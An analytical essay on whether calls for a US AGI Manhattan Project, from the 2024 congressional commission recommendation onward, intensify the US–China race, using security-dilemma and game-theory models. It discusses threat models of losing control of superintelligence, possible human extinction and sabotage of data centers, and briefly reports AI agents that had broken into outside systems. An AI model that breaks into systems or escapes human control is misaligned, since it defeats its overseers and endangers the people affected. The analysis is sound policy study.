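# Do calls for an AGI Manhattan Project intensify the US–China race?

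## What was proposed and what came of it

Since 2024, several American writers and one advisory body to Congress have urged the United States government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive domains. Some of the writers aim higher, at superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They want a crash program led and funded by the state, usually modeled on the wartime Manhattan Project.

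Critics of the proposals say that Chinese leaders will take a public call for an AGI Manhattan Project as a sign of hostile intent and respond with a program of their own or with sabotage. This objection applies whether or not the American program would work. Others reply that the two countries were already racing. Such disputes tend to conflate three questions: whether a race exists, whether an American crash program would intensify it, and whether calls for a program intensify it by themselves, before any program begins. A person can consistently answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

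The Manhattan Project was the American program that produced the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, when many physicists, some of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build such a weapon first. The government paid for the work and owned the plants, though companies such as DuPont built and ran much of it under contract. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, and the United States used two against Japan that August. Almost nobody had argued for the project in public. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a private letter in 1939, and most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for. An open call for an AGI Manhattan Project differs in this respect, because it alerts a rival, which wartime secrecy was meant to avoid.

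### The calls of 2024

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a government superintelligence project for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI capabilities had grown fairly predictably with "effective compute", a measure that combines the hardware behind an AI system with the efficiency of its algorithms. If the trend held, millions of AI systems would take over AI research, and superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade. Before then, he predicted, demonstrations or accidents would alarm the national security agencies, and the president would consider measures that sounded outrageous in 2024, from locking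 down the laboratories to nationalizing the research.

Much of that is a forecast. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone asked for one. But he also wanted it, because he thought that no start-up could keep such a technology out of Chinese hands and that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work. Because the essay mixes prediction with advocacy, it is hard to interpret as a signal. A Chinese analyst who took it seriously would learn mostly what a well-connected young researcher thought events would force the American government to do, and little about what the government intended.

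Five months later the idea gained an official sponsor, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security and to report on it every year. The commission can make recommendations, but it cannot fund a program, write rules, or bind anyone who does.

On 19 November 2024 the USCC sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first asked Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build AGI. The report defines AGI loosely. It starts with the usual idea of systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to superintelligence. Most of the talk about decisive and permanent advantage concerns superintelligence,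 so a reader abroad could fairly ask which of the two the commissioners wanted their country to race for.

The proposal named two measures. It called on Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to fund those contracts. Federal agencies ordinarily depend on annual appropriations, so a company that builds a data center for the government risks losing its funding the following year. A multiyear contract shifts much of that risk to the government.

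The other measure concerns the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government rate an order so that the supplier must fill it before those of ordinary customers. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programs of the highest urgency. The commissioners wanted the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which would put the AGI project ahead of every commercial buyer and most of the armed forces for chips and servers.

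They specified little else and offered no funding plan, as Digital Watch noted in *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. Neither measure deals with secrecy, who would control the finished system, or the chance that nobody could control it. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and they agreed that this recommendation was among the ten most important. But the vote covered the whole report, including sections on military planning for an age of drones and customs rules for low-value parcels, so it doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI.

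Two commissioners defended the idea to Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it to his colleagues, said that everyone was heading toward AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. He described the program as a set of contracts with AI companies, and noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. When the interviewer raised the danger of humans losing control of such a system, he acknowledged that there were risks but said he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried less about light regulation than about complacency "as China surged ahead".

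The commissioners' case for urgency relied heavily on assumption, and critics soon complained that there was little evidence of a Chinese AGI program to support it. Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it had pulled ahead. The advice looked shrewd because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had startled American markets in late January with a cheap and capable model. But a Chinese planner who assumed the same about the Americans would also conclude that his country must act decisively, and after November 2024 he could cite a published recommendation to Congress in support.

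### A more guarded version

Harris and Harris published their own design in April 2025, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory staff and constitutional lawyers. They shared the commission's view of the stakes but put it more strongly, arguing that whoever first built and controlled superintelligence would gain a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. They were worried about security at the American laboratories, and judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading one. China's security services might therefore learn of a breakthrough in California before their American counterparts did. Harris and Harris argued that the United States would have no real lead until someone secured the laboratories.

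Harris and Harris's proposal is largely a list of obstacles. American data centers depend on Chinese components that could carry surveillance devices or the means of sabotage, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Replacing those supply chains would take years. The laboratories' habit of moving fast conflicts with the discipline that state secrets require. Harris and Harris also accepted that superintelligence might prove impossible to control. They wanted a national project to keep checking how well its control techniques worked, and to decide which capabilities to build, and when, based on the results. They proposed oversight modeled on the nuclear chain of command, with safeguards to stop any one person or group from using the system unchecked. They left open whether the government should nationalize the laboratories or hire them, and they listed steps they thought worthwhile even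 without a national project.

This is more careful than the commission's two procurement measures, but Harris and Harris were blunter about China. They wrote that the project must be part, from the start, of an offensive counterintelligence effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries", and that new AI capabilities should be used in offensive operations as they became available. They expected China to do the same. In one scenario that national security professionals described to them, China waits until an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the laboratory and finishes the work at home. Of the American proposals, this one was the most likely to alarm a Chinese security official, despite its caution about the technology. Demands for speed are common in industrial policy, but a plan to build superintelligence and cripple everyone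 else's attempts looks much more like a bid for dominance.

### What Washington did

The commissioners did not publicly repeat their AGI recommendation the next year. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 entries, and none in the open text asks for an AGI program. Quantum computing replaced AGI as the national goal. The commissioners wrote that Congress should commit the country to "Quantum First" by 2030, with an advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) put the proposal in its headline. The commissioners argued for it much as Kuiken had argued for AGI. They presumed that China was racing towards quantum computers able to break codes, and that it was probably hiding its most advanced work.

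On AI, they turned to narrower measures. They wanted tracking technology in export-controlled chips, a rule that would let Chinese customers rent certain advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them, and a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. Recommendation 8, on advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot know whether it still calls for the AGI program.

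The commission's published work in 2026 moved further from the idea of a single race to a finish line. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper, still includes the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of terms, but it focuses on a different advantage, which China may gain by spreading open AI models through its factories and collecting the data those factories produce. Controls on the chips used to train large models might do little to prevent that. In August, Kuiken himself, speaking about a paper on Chinese data policy, called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation". The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported his remark to Chinese readers in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

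Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program to Axios, were chair and vice chair of the USCC by the time its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. Even so, the program seems to have stayed off the report's list of 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report, describes independent security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. It also describes a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that their sales did not take manufacturing capacity away from American needs. The summary covers an "American Data Initiative" too, but no AGI program. It does not go through all 30 recommendations, so it could have left out a minor mention of the program, but it would hardly have left the program out if it were again the top recommendation.

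There is no sign that Congress acted on the 2024 recommendation either, and by late 2026 lawmakers were leaning toward restricting advanced AI instead. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review of pending bills, describes interest from both parties in mandatory kill switches, compulsory safety frameworks for the most advanced models, and even bans on superintelligence. The debate over China was about chips, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) treats whether the year-end defense bill will tighten export controls as the open question. The lack of any public sign is slightly weaker evidence here than it would be for most policies, because the original Manhattan Project was funded in secret. But the commission envisioned a program run through large commercial contracts, which would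 be difficult to hide for two years.

The White House invoked the Manhattan Project for a program different from the AGI project that had been proposed. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, describing a race for global dominance in AI and calling for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department descends from the wartime project, compared the mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The order directed the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers, its national laboratories and the government's scientific datasets into one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science, and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

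The Genesis Mission resembles a crash program in that the state leads it and the national laboratories do much of the work. But its goal is to use AI as a tool for physics, chemistry and engineering, not to build a general intelligence before China does. It also began without the dedicated funding that the commission had wanted from Congress, because a president cannot appropriate money by executive order. The comparison to the Manhattan Project may matter more to the US–China race than what the program contains. Wright had spoken of AI as a second Manhattan Project since early 2025, and in May of that year his department publicly called it the next one. The president then attached the comparison to a federal AI program, which a foreign observer could understandably mistake for an effort to build general intelligence first.

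The administration took two more steps in autumn 2026. In one, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) classes the accord among the voluntary measures that industry and government took in response to a month of alarm about AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Binding rules meanwhile stalled in the Senate. By then OpenAI had joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and had paused training of its most capable models, whereas a crash program would pay both companies to speed up.

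Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel agency. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks. The group has a coordinating role and will not operate as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*), which a crash program would need.

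The name is also misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write it instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as far as the law allowed, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the administration has yet to propose a definition. So when Trump says that America must continue "to lead the World in Super Intelligence", he may mean only leadership in AI, which American presidents have wanted for years. That ambiguity is hard to convey in translation. The attitude behind the 2024 recommendation has clearly lasted longer than the recommendation itself. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

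### The causal claim

The claim that calls for a crash program intensify the race has three steps. First, Chinese leaders, or the officials who advise them, notice the call and read it as hostile, as evidence that the United States wants a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others. Second, this reading leads China to start or enlarge a crash program of its own when it would otherwise have waited or done less. Third, it leads China to preventive sabotage, disabling the American project by covert, cyber or military means before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised this last danger as an objection to a Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

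Both responses, a matching program and sabotage, depend on Chinese leaders reading the commission's recommendation as hostile. If they ignored it, or had already assumed the worst about American aims, it changed nothing. A government can start a matching program because of a rumor, in case the rumor is true. Sabotage needs a target, such as a data center or a supply chain, and a recommendation to Congress doesn't provide one. Private laboratories are possible targets, but they existed before anyone called for a national project, so it would be hard to show that the call led to an attack on them.

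Timing also makes the effect of the call hard to isolate. A Chinese move in 2026 might be a response to the Genesis Mission, chip controls or the progress of American companies, and only distantly, if at all, to what an advisory body wrote in 2024. The best period to look for an effect of the call alone is the year between the commission's report and Trump's order of November 2025, but that year also included the DeepSeek shock, an ongoing dispute over chip exports and the Department of Energy's own talk of a new Manhattan Project.

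## How a public call could make a rival race harder

We can't tell from dates alone whether the commission's call affected China, so it helps to know when such a call should have an effect. Political scientists have argued since the early Cold War over whether a state that arms to protect itself calms its rivals or provokes them, and economists have modeled parts of the argument using game theory. Most of this work is about fleets, missiles and troops. The commission only published a recommendation, so applying the theory here requires asking whether a recommendation can affect a rival the way weapons can.

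### Spirals and deterrence

A security dilemma exists when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account. States can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also seize German trade and cut Germany off from its colonies. British ministers saw their own fleet as defensive and the German one as a threat. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was directed against Britain, but argued that the British fleet also threatened Germany, whatever the ministers intended.

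Jervis thought the security dilemma was most severe when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell the means of attack from the means of defense. Superintelligence, as its advocates describe it, meets both conditions. The first state to build it could overwhelm the rest, and a data center that trains a medical model looks much like one that trains a weapon.

In Jervis's spiral model, two states that want only safety arm against each other, and each sees the other's arms as proof of bad intentions and adds to its own. He contrasted this with deterrence, in which the rival does want to expand and sees restraint as weakness. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the two models "similar in kind and opposite in substance", because in both a state ends up in a war it didn't intend after wrongly expecting the other side to comply, in response to threats in a spiral and to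 concessions in a failure of deterrence.

The two models therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether tough talk is wise. A loud American call for a crash program could frighten Chinese leaders into starting their own if they would have held back as long as the Americans did. But if they were determined to reach superintelligence first and were only watching for signs of complacency, the call might convince them that they could not win easily.

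We cannot tell from either model which kind of rival China is. Jervis (1968) observed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that the Cold War scholars who feared spirals and those who trusted deterrence disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, and not really about values, methods or the general nature of international politics. Much of the dispute over an AGI Manhattan Project is likewise about what China wants, and people on both sides present what are mostly opinions about Beijing as theories of signaling.

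Treating a rival as insecure or as aggressive can be disastrous when the judgment is wrong. In the 1930s the British treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. That policy might have suited a different Germany, but in Jervis's words it "helped destroy Europe". He found the opposite mistake in a 1949 Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning only an aggressor would object, so every objection is evidence of aggression. An American who argued the same way about AGI would treat a Chinese protest against the commission's recommendation as proof that the United States needed the program.

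Jervis also described something close to the effect of a public call in discussing the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Several hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers a share of the stag to anything else. But any of them can leave to catch a rabbit, and then the others go hungry. If one hunter says he doubts the others will stay, they begin to fear that he will leave. That makes them more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too. The hunt can fail even though everyone wanted the stag and nobody had left when he spoke.

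### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) applied this reasoning to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They took two assumptions from the people who wanted to race and asked what else followed from them. They did not try to predict when anyone would build superintelligence.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to have it. Katzke and Futerman argued that this would require a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene to stop it. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They doubted that AGI would necessarily do either, because a country might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by building it first. Their doubt applies to the commission's recommendation, which named AGI.

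The second assumption is that states are reasonably rational, care about their survival above all, and understand what superintelligence could do. If this were not true of China, it would not be competing with the US to build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman derived three dangers from these assumptions, one of which is war. If China's leaders believed that an American project was about to cancel their nuclear deterrent, they would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project. Others later developed this argument into a theory of deterrence. China's leaders might prefer to steal the research, but better American security would make theft harder and an attack more attractive.

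Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they could not control it. The sudden leap in capability that would produce a decisive advantage would also leave them the least time to develop methods of control, and competition would pull researchers away from that work. Katzke and Futerman claimed that anyone who believes AGI would bring a decisive advantage should consider loss of control more likely and more serious, but they took no position on how likely it is.

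The last danger is to American democracy. Whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as the United States would have over other countries. A race would increase this danger because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret.

All three dangers come from a program, not directly from a call for one. But Katzke and Futerman wrote that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals were unaware of what superintelligence meant, were deceived about American progress, or believed they could win. A public call makes rivals more likely to understand what superintelligence means and harder to deceive. Katzke and Futerman also thought that advocates had already given China and Russia clear reason to worry. They quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written of "robust military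 superiority" for democracies and of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If racing brings war, loss of control over AI or the end of the constitution, neither government should want to race alone, and each would race only because it feared the other would.

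That fear doesn't have to be great. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, and would hold back only if it put the chance of China building it below 10%.

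The argument's weak point is its ranking of outcomes, because leaders may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint even if their citizens would not. A president who expected to command the system might welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger, and China's leaders do not govern a liberal democracy that it could undermine. Leaders may also think that their engineers can control the system, or that an enemy would not dare to attack it. The second assumption covers only the strategic importance of superintelligence, which a government could fully understand while still being overconfident about its ability to handle the technology.

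Advocates of racing often leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Jervis found an early case in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain, Russia, or both built the line, and favored building it. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis described as "strongly biasing the analysis". Kuiken made the same incomplete comparison when he told Axios that he would rather the American government have AGI than the Chinese government, which leaves open whether he would prefer that neither had it.

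### A worked example

Suppose a state's leaders value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2, and restraint while the rival races at 0. If they think the rival will race with probability p, the expected value of restraint is 4(1 − p), and the expected value of racing is 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is below 1/3.

Suppose the leaders put this chance at 25%, then hear a prominent call for a crash program in the rival country. How much they should revise their estimate depends on how much more likely such a call is under a hostile government, one that intends to race, than under a peaceful one. If it is twice as likely, the odds of a race double from 1:3 to 2:3, and the estimate rises to 40%. That is above the threshold, so the state races. If the call is only 1.2 times as likely under a hostile government, the estimate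 rises to about 29% and the state continues to hold back. With a starting estimate of 25%, the call leads the state to race only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely under a hostile government.

The result also depends on what the leaders believed before:

| Estimate before the call | After a call 1.2 times as likely from a hostile government | After a call twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12%: holds back | 18%: holds back |
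| 25% | 29%: holds back | 40%: races |
| 30% | 34%: races | 46%: races |
| 40% (already racing) | 44%: races | 57%: races |

A call therefore changes a government's decision only if that government was already close to racing. Leaders who trust their rival can ignore a fairly alarming call, while a weak hint is enough for leaders who already see a 30% chance of a race. A government that already expected a race would have raced without the call.

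If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p and restraint 4 − 4p, so racing is better at every value of p and a public call cannot change the choice. People who say the race exists regardless of what Americans say are, in effect, claiming that Chinese leaders rank the outcomes this way, which is an empirical question.

But governments can also choose how hard to race, which a game with only two options leaves out. The advantage of racing over restraint is 3p − 1 in the trust dilemma above and 1 + p in the prisoner's dilemma. Both rise as the rival looks more likely to race, so a government that has already decided to race might still spend more after hearing a call. The call could therefore have made China race harder even if China was already racing before November 2024, which weakens the objection that the race already existed.

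A call can also change the payoffs by persuading the rival that coming second would be worse than it had thought. Suppose that the leaders in the first example read in an American report that superintelligence brings permanent advantage, and now value restraint while the United States races at −4 instead of 0. The threshold for racing falls from 1/3 to 1/7. If they put the chance of the United States racing at 25%, they now race, although their opinion of American intentions hasn't changed. Jervis advised a state that wanted cooperation to understate both what it would gain by exploiting the other side and what it would lose by being exploited, but the case for a crash program depends on emphasizing both.

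Katzke and Futerman used different payoffs, with 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. They probably swapped these two figures, because as printed they make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, which contradicts the paper's text. With the figures switched, a state holds back until it thinks its rival is at least 8/9 likely to race. A state that started at 25% would keep holding back after a public call unless a hostile government was at least 24 times as likely to make that call as a non-hostile one.

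The numbers in *The Manhattan Trap* only illustrate a ranking, but the paper does argue that the wide gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing lets states trust each other without perfect inspection. If so, the gap should also let them tolerate alarming speeches. Critics who cite the paper against the commission's call rarely notice that this argument, its most hopeful, makes the call look less dangerous.

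The hopeful argument, however, is hard to reconcile with the paper's first assumption. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a state that holds back while its rival races may permanently lose its independence. If that outcome is scored at −100 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 89% to about 7%. Leaders who believe both that racing is terrible and that coming second is terrible might race or hold back, depending on which belief is stronger.

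### When a third party provokes both sides

So far the example has treated the call as coming from the rival government, but the commission had no power to start a program, and Aschenbrenner had even less. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, models whether someone without power can still push two governments into conflict. They had in mind events such as the December 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants who, they wrote, were sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilized, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border, where they had been putting pressure on militants, to the Indian border.

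In the model, the leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. If both choose the dovish one, each gets 0. A leader who acts hawkishly pays a private cost, c, and gains a benefit, μ, if the other side was dovish. A dovish leader who faces a hawk loses d. If the other side is hawkish with probability p, a leader gains this much by choosing the hawkish action:

μ − c + (d − μ)p

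Hawkishness becomes more attractive as the other side grows more hawkish only when d is larger than μ, that is, when being caught off guard hurts more than catching the other side off guard helps. Economists then call the two sides' actions strategic complements. The first worked example fits this case. Subtracting 4 from each payoff, so that mutual restraint is worth 0, gives μ = 1, c = 2 and d = 4, and the formula becomes 3p − 1, as before.

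The model also includes a provocateur in country A who wants A's leader to act hawkishly, and everyone knows this. He knows his own leader's cost, which B's leader does not, and he can only make a public statement. Baliga and Sjöström proved that there is always an equilibrium in which his statement influences both leaders. In that equilibrium, he speaks only when A's leader is a "weak moderate", someone who would otherwise have stayed dovish but will turn hawkish out of fear. B's leader sees the provocation and very probably turns hawkish. A's leader expects that and turns hawkish too. This can happen even if neither leader thinks the provocateur is wise or well-meaning, because each expects the other to react.

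Even the provocateur's silence does harm. B's leader infers from it that A's leader is not a weak moderate, and becomes more hawkish than if there had been no provocateur. A's leader then becomes more hawkish in response. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), an account of the research from Baliga's business school, compares this silence to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, even if A's leader is among the most hawkish and agrees with him.

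If μ is larger than d, each side instead becomes less inclined to be hawkish as the other grows more hawkish, so their actions are strategic substitutes. A provocateur then cannot manipulate anyone, because a provocation that hardened B would make A back down, the opposite of what he wants. But a pacifist in country A can succeed by holding a peace rally that makes B more aggressive and persuades a fairly tough leader of A to back down. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that "Dovish extremist action cannot work", but in the model that is true only when actions are strategic complements.

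The game of Chicken is the familiar example of substitutes. Jervis pointed out that a conflict becomes Chicken when each side would still like to exploit the other but both consider a clash the worst outcome, worse than giving way. If racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4, restraint while the rival races 0, and a race between both −1, a state races when it puts the chance that its rival will race below one half, and holds back when it puts that chance above one half. In this game, a convincing American call would help the United States because it would scare China out of the race.

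It is not obvious which case applies to superintelligence. In a later bargaining model, Baliga and Sjöström (2016, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*) found that actions are substitutes if conflict is very damaging or if moving first brings only a small advantage. The commissioners thought the advantage of moving first was enormous, which points toward complements and suggests that the call they supported would backfire. Katzke and Futerman opposed the call, but their view that a race could end in war or extinction points toward substitutes, in which case the call might work.

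The commissioners are also a poor match for the provocateur. They wanted to persuade Congress directly, and nothing suggests they hoped to do so by frightening China. But one extension of the 2012 model fits their position well. In it, the provocateur is unsure what kind of leader his own country has, and a provocation can backfire by making B hawkish while A stays dovish. If Chinese planners acted on the commission's recommendation while Congress did not, the United States got a tougher competitor without the crash program meant to beat it.

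### What makes a call informative

In the worked example, the commission's call could be closer to twice as likely to come from a hostile government as from a non-hostile one, or closer to 1.2 times as likely. Nobody has measured this ratio, but some features of a call should raise or lower it.

How much a rival can learn from a public call depends most obviously on who makes it. A commission whose job is to look for dangers in trade with China might well recommend a race whether or not the president wanted one. A rival who knows this should learn little about the president's intentions from the recommendation. The same words in a presidential order or a budget request would be much stronger evidence.

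Foreign readers don't always distinguish an advisory commission's views from government policy. Jervis suggested that governments tend to see other states as more hostile, centralized and disciplined than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents represented official policy, so both grew more suspicious. Chinese analysts who treated an American advisory commission's views as official policy would be making a similar mistake. The mistake is easier to make about a foreign government because officials usually see its final decisions without the messy process they know from their own.

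It also matters whether the speaker gives anything up. Anyone can recommend a crash program without sacrificing anything, but a government that pays for one, or lets AGI orders displace the Pentagon's other purchases, gives up something it wanted. Katzke and Futerman regarded even a public promise of restraint as a relatively weak commitment, because the embarrassment of breaking it is trivial when a state's survival is at stake. In the worked example, a state always does better if its rival holds back, whether or not it means to race itself. Peaceful and hostile governments therefore both have a reason to sound peaceful, and promises of restraint reveal little. A rival may take open talk of racing more seriously, because a government that talks this way damages its own position.

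This inference is weaker in the American case, because the people who make the calls are usually addressing an audience at home. A commissioner who wants money from Congress has a strong reason to describe the race as urgent, and may not think much about how he sounds in Beijing. Chinese readers mostly learn from him that such arguments are popular in Washington, which is useful but not enough to predict what the president will do.

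Chinese planners can also watch what Americans build. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's paper published by AI Frontiers, lists new controls on chip exports, an order by President Biden to speed up AI infrastructure, and Stargate, a private data center venture. Stargate's investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, compared with the roughly $30 billion in today's money that the original Manhattan Project cost. All three came in the two months or so after the commission's report, so its recommendation could still have been news when it appeared. By late January 2025, though, a Chinese planner had good reason to suspect a race with or without it. The call might matter more as a guide to what the data centers were for, because a statement of purpose is some of the best evidence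 available when a rival cannot tell a commercial project from a strategic one by looking at it.

The stated purpose therefore matters. A peaceful government might well call for protecting the laboratories from theft, or for keeping up in case China races. A call to acquire a decisive advantage first and disrupt everyone else's attempts, as Harris and Harris proposed, is much likelier to come from a government that wants dominance. Speakers tend to overlook how they sound because, as Jervis noted, people who don't hide their intentions usually assume that others see those intentions accurately. Khrushchev was more careful during the Cuban missile crisis. When he offered to withdraw his missiles, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States, so that Kennedy would see no need to strike first. An American who called for a crash program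 could likewise say what would make it unnecessary, such as inspections or a Chinese commitment not to build superintelligence. The commission's two procurement measures included no such conditions.

Yet a defensive purpose can only partly reassure a rival. When Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure", Jervis commented that the problem was the consequences of British policy, not British wishes. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, a country that built it purely for defense would still have that power, and its next government would inherit it.

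Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined race rhetoric more broadly in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), years before the commission's recommendation. They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of running one and those of winning it. They argued that talk of a race can help start one, and that even if no race exists, such talk can do harm by encouraging fear and making safety harder to discuss openly. They wanted researchers to avoid it and to present AI as something countries could develop together for common benefit.

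In the worked example, a call matters only if it changes what a rival's leaders believe. Under Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, a call could also work more slowly, by changing what people in both countries regard as normal. A Chinese ministry that wanted a larger AI budget could quote the American commission in its request whether or not anyone there felt threatened. But they argue only that race rhetoric is a risk, and they didn't measure how often it has changed a government's plans. The effect is also hard to test because such rhetoric spreads most easily when countries are already competing, and in 2018 they could already point to China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

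## The argument that a crash project invites sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would try to disable an American crash program for superintelligence before it succeeded. That outcome would be quicker and more violent than the one Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, in which talk of a race slowly changes what governments regard as normal.

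Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt had run Google and chaired a national commission on AI and security, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and the Pentagon. All three wanted to keep American AI competitive and advanced chips out of dangerous hands, but they opposed an attempt at strategic monopoly.

### Why China would not wait

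The argument starts from the threat China would face if the United States were about to build superintelligence alone. If the Americans controlled the system, they could use it to dominate China. If they lost control of it, it might destroy China along with everyone else. Either outcome would threaten Chinese leaders' survival, so they wouldn't have to guess which would happen. American assurances wouldn't help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later pointed out that Russia would hardly relax if Washington promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

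This argument is broader than the security dilemma because it includes the danger of losing control of the AI. A government that fully trusted American intentions could still doubt that American engineers could control the system, and Hendrycks and Khoja thought even allies would have good reason for alarm.

China would also have the means to act. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that engineers can't easily put them underground. Satellites can detect them, missiles can reach them, and foreign intelligence services can infiltrate the staff. Hendrycks and Khoja added that security at most laboratories was lax, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort away from the project's research.

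Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang drew the possible outcomes of an American project as a tree that branches on four questions: whether China disables the project, whether the Americans outpace China, whether they keep control once AI systems are improving themselves, and whether they end up with superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The government gets what it wanted only if all four go in its favor. Even with an 80% chance at each, the probability of that is about 41%. In one branch, nobody sabotages the project or loses control of it, but it produces no superintelligence and barely changes the balance of power, and Beijing still condemns it as a bid for monopoly. They concluded that the typical result is "extreme escalation" and that the worst is human extinction.

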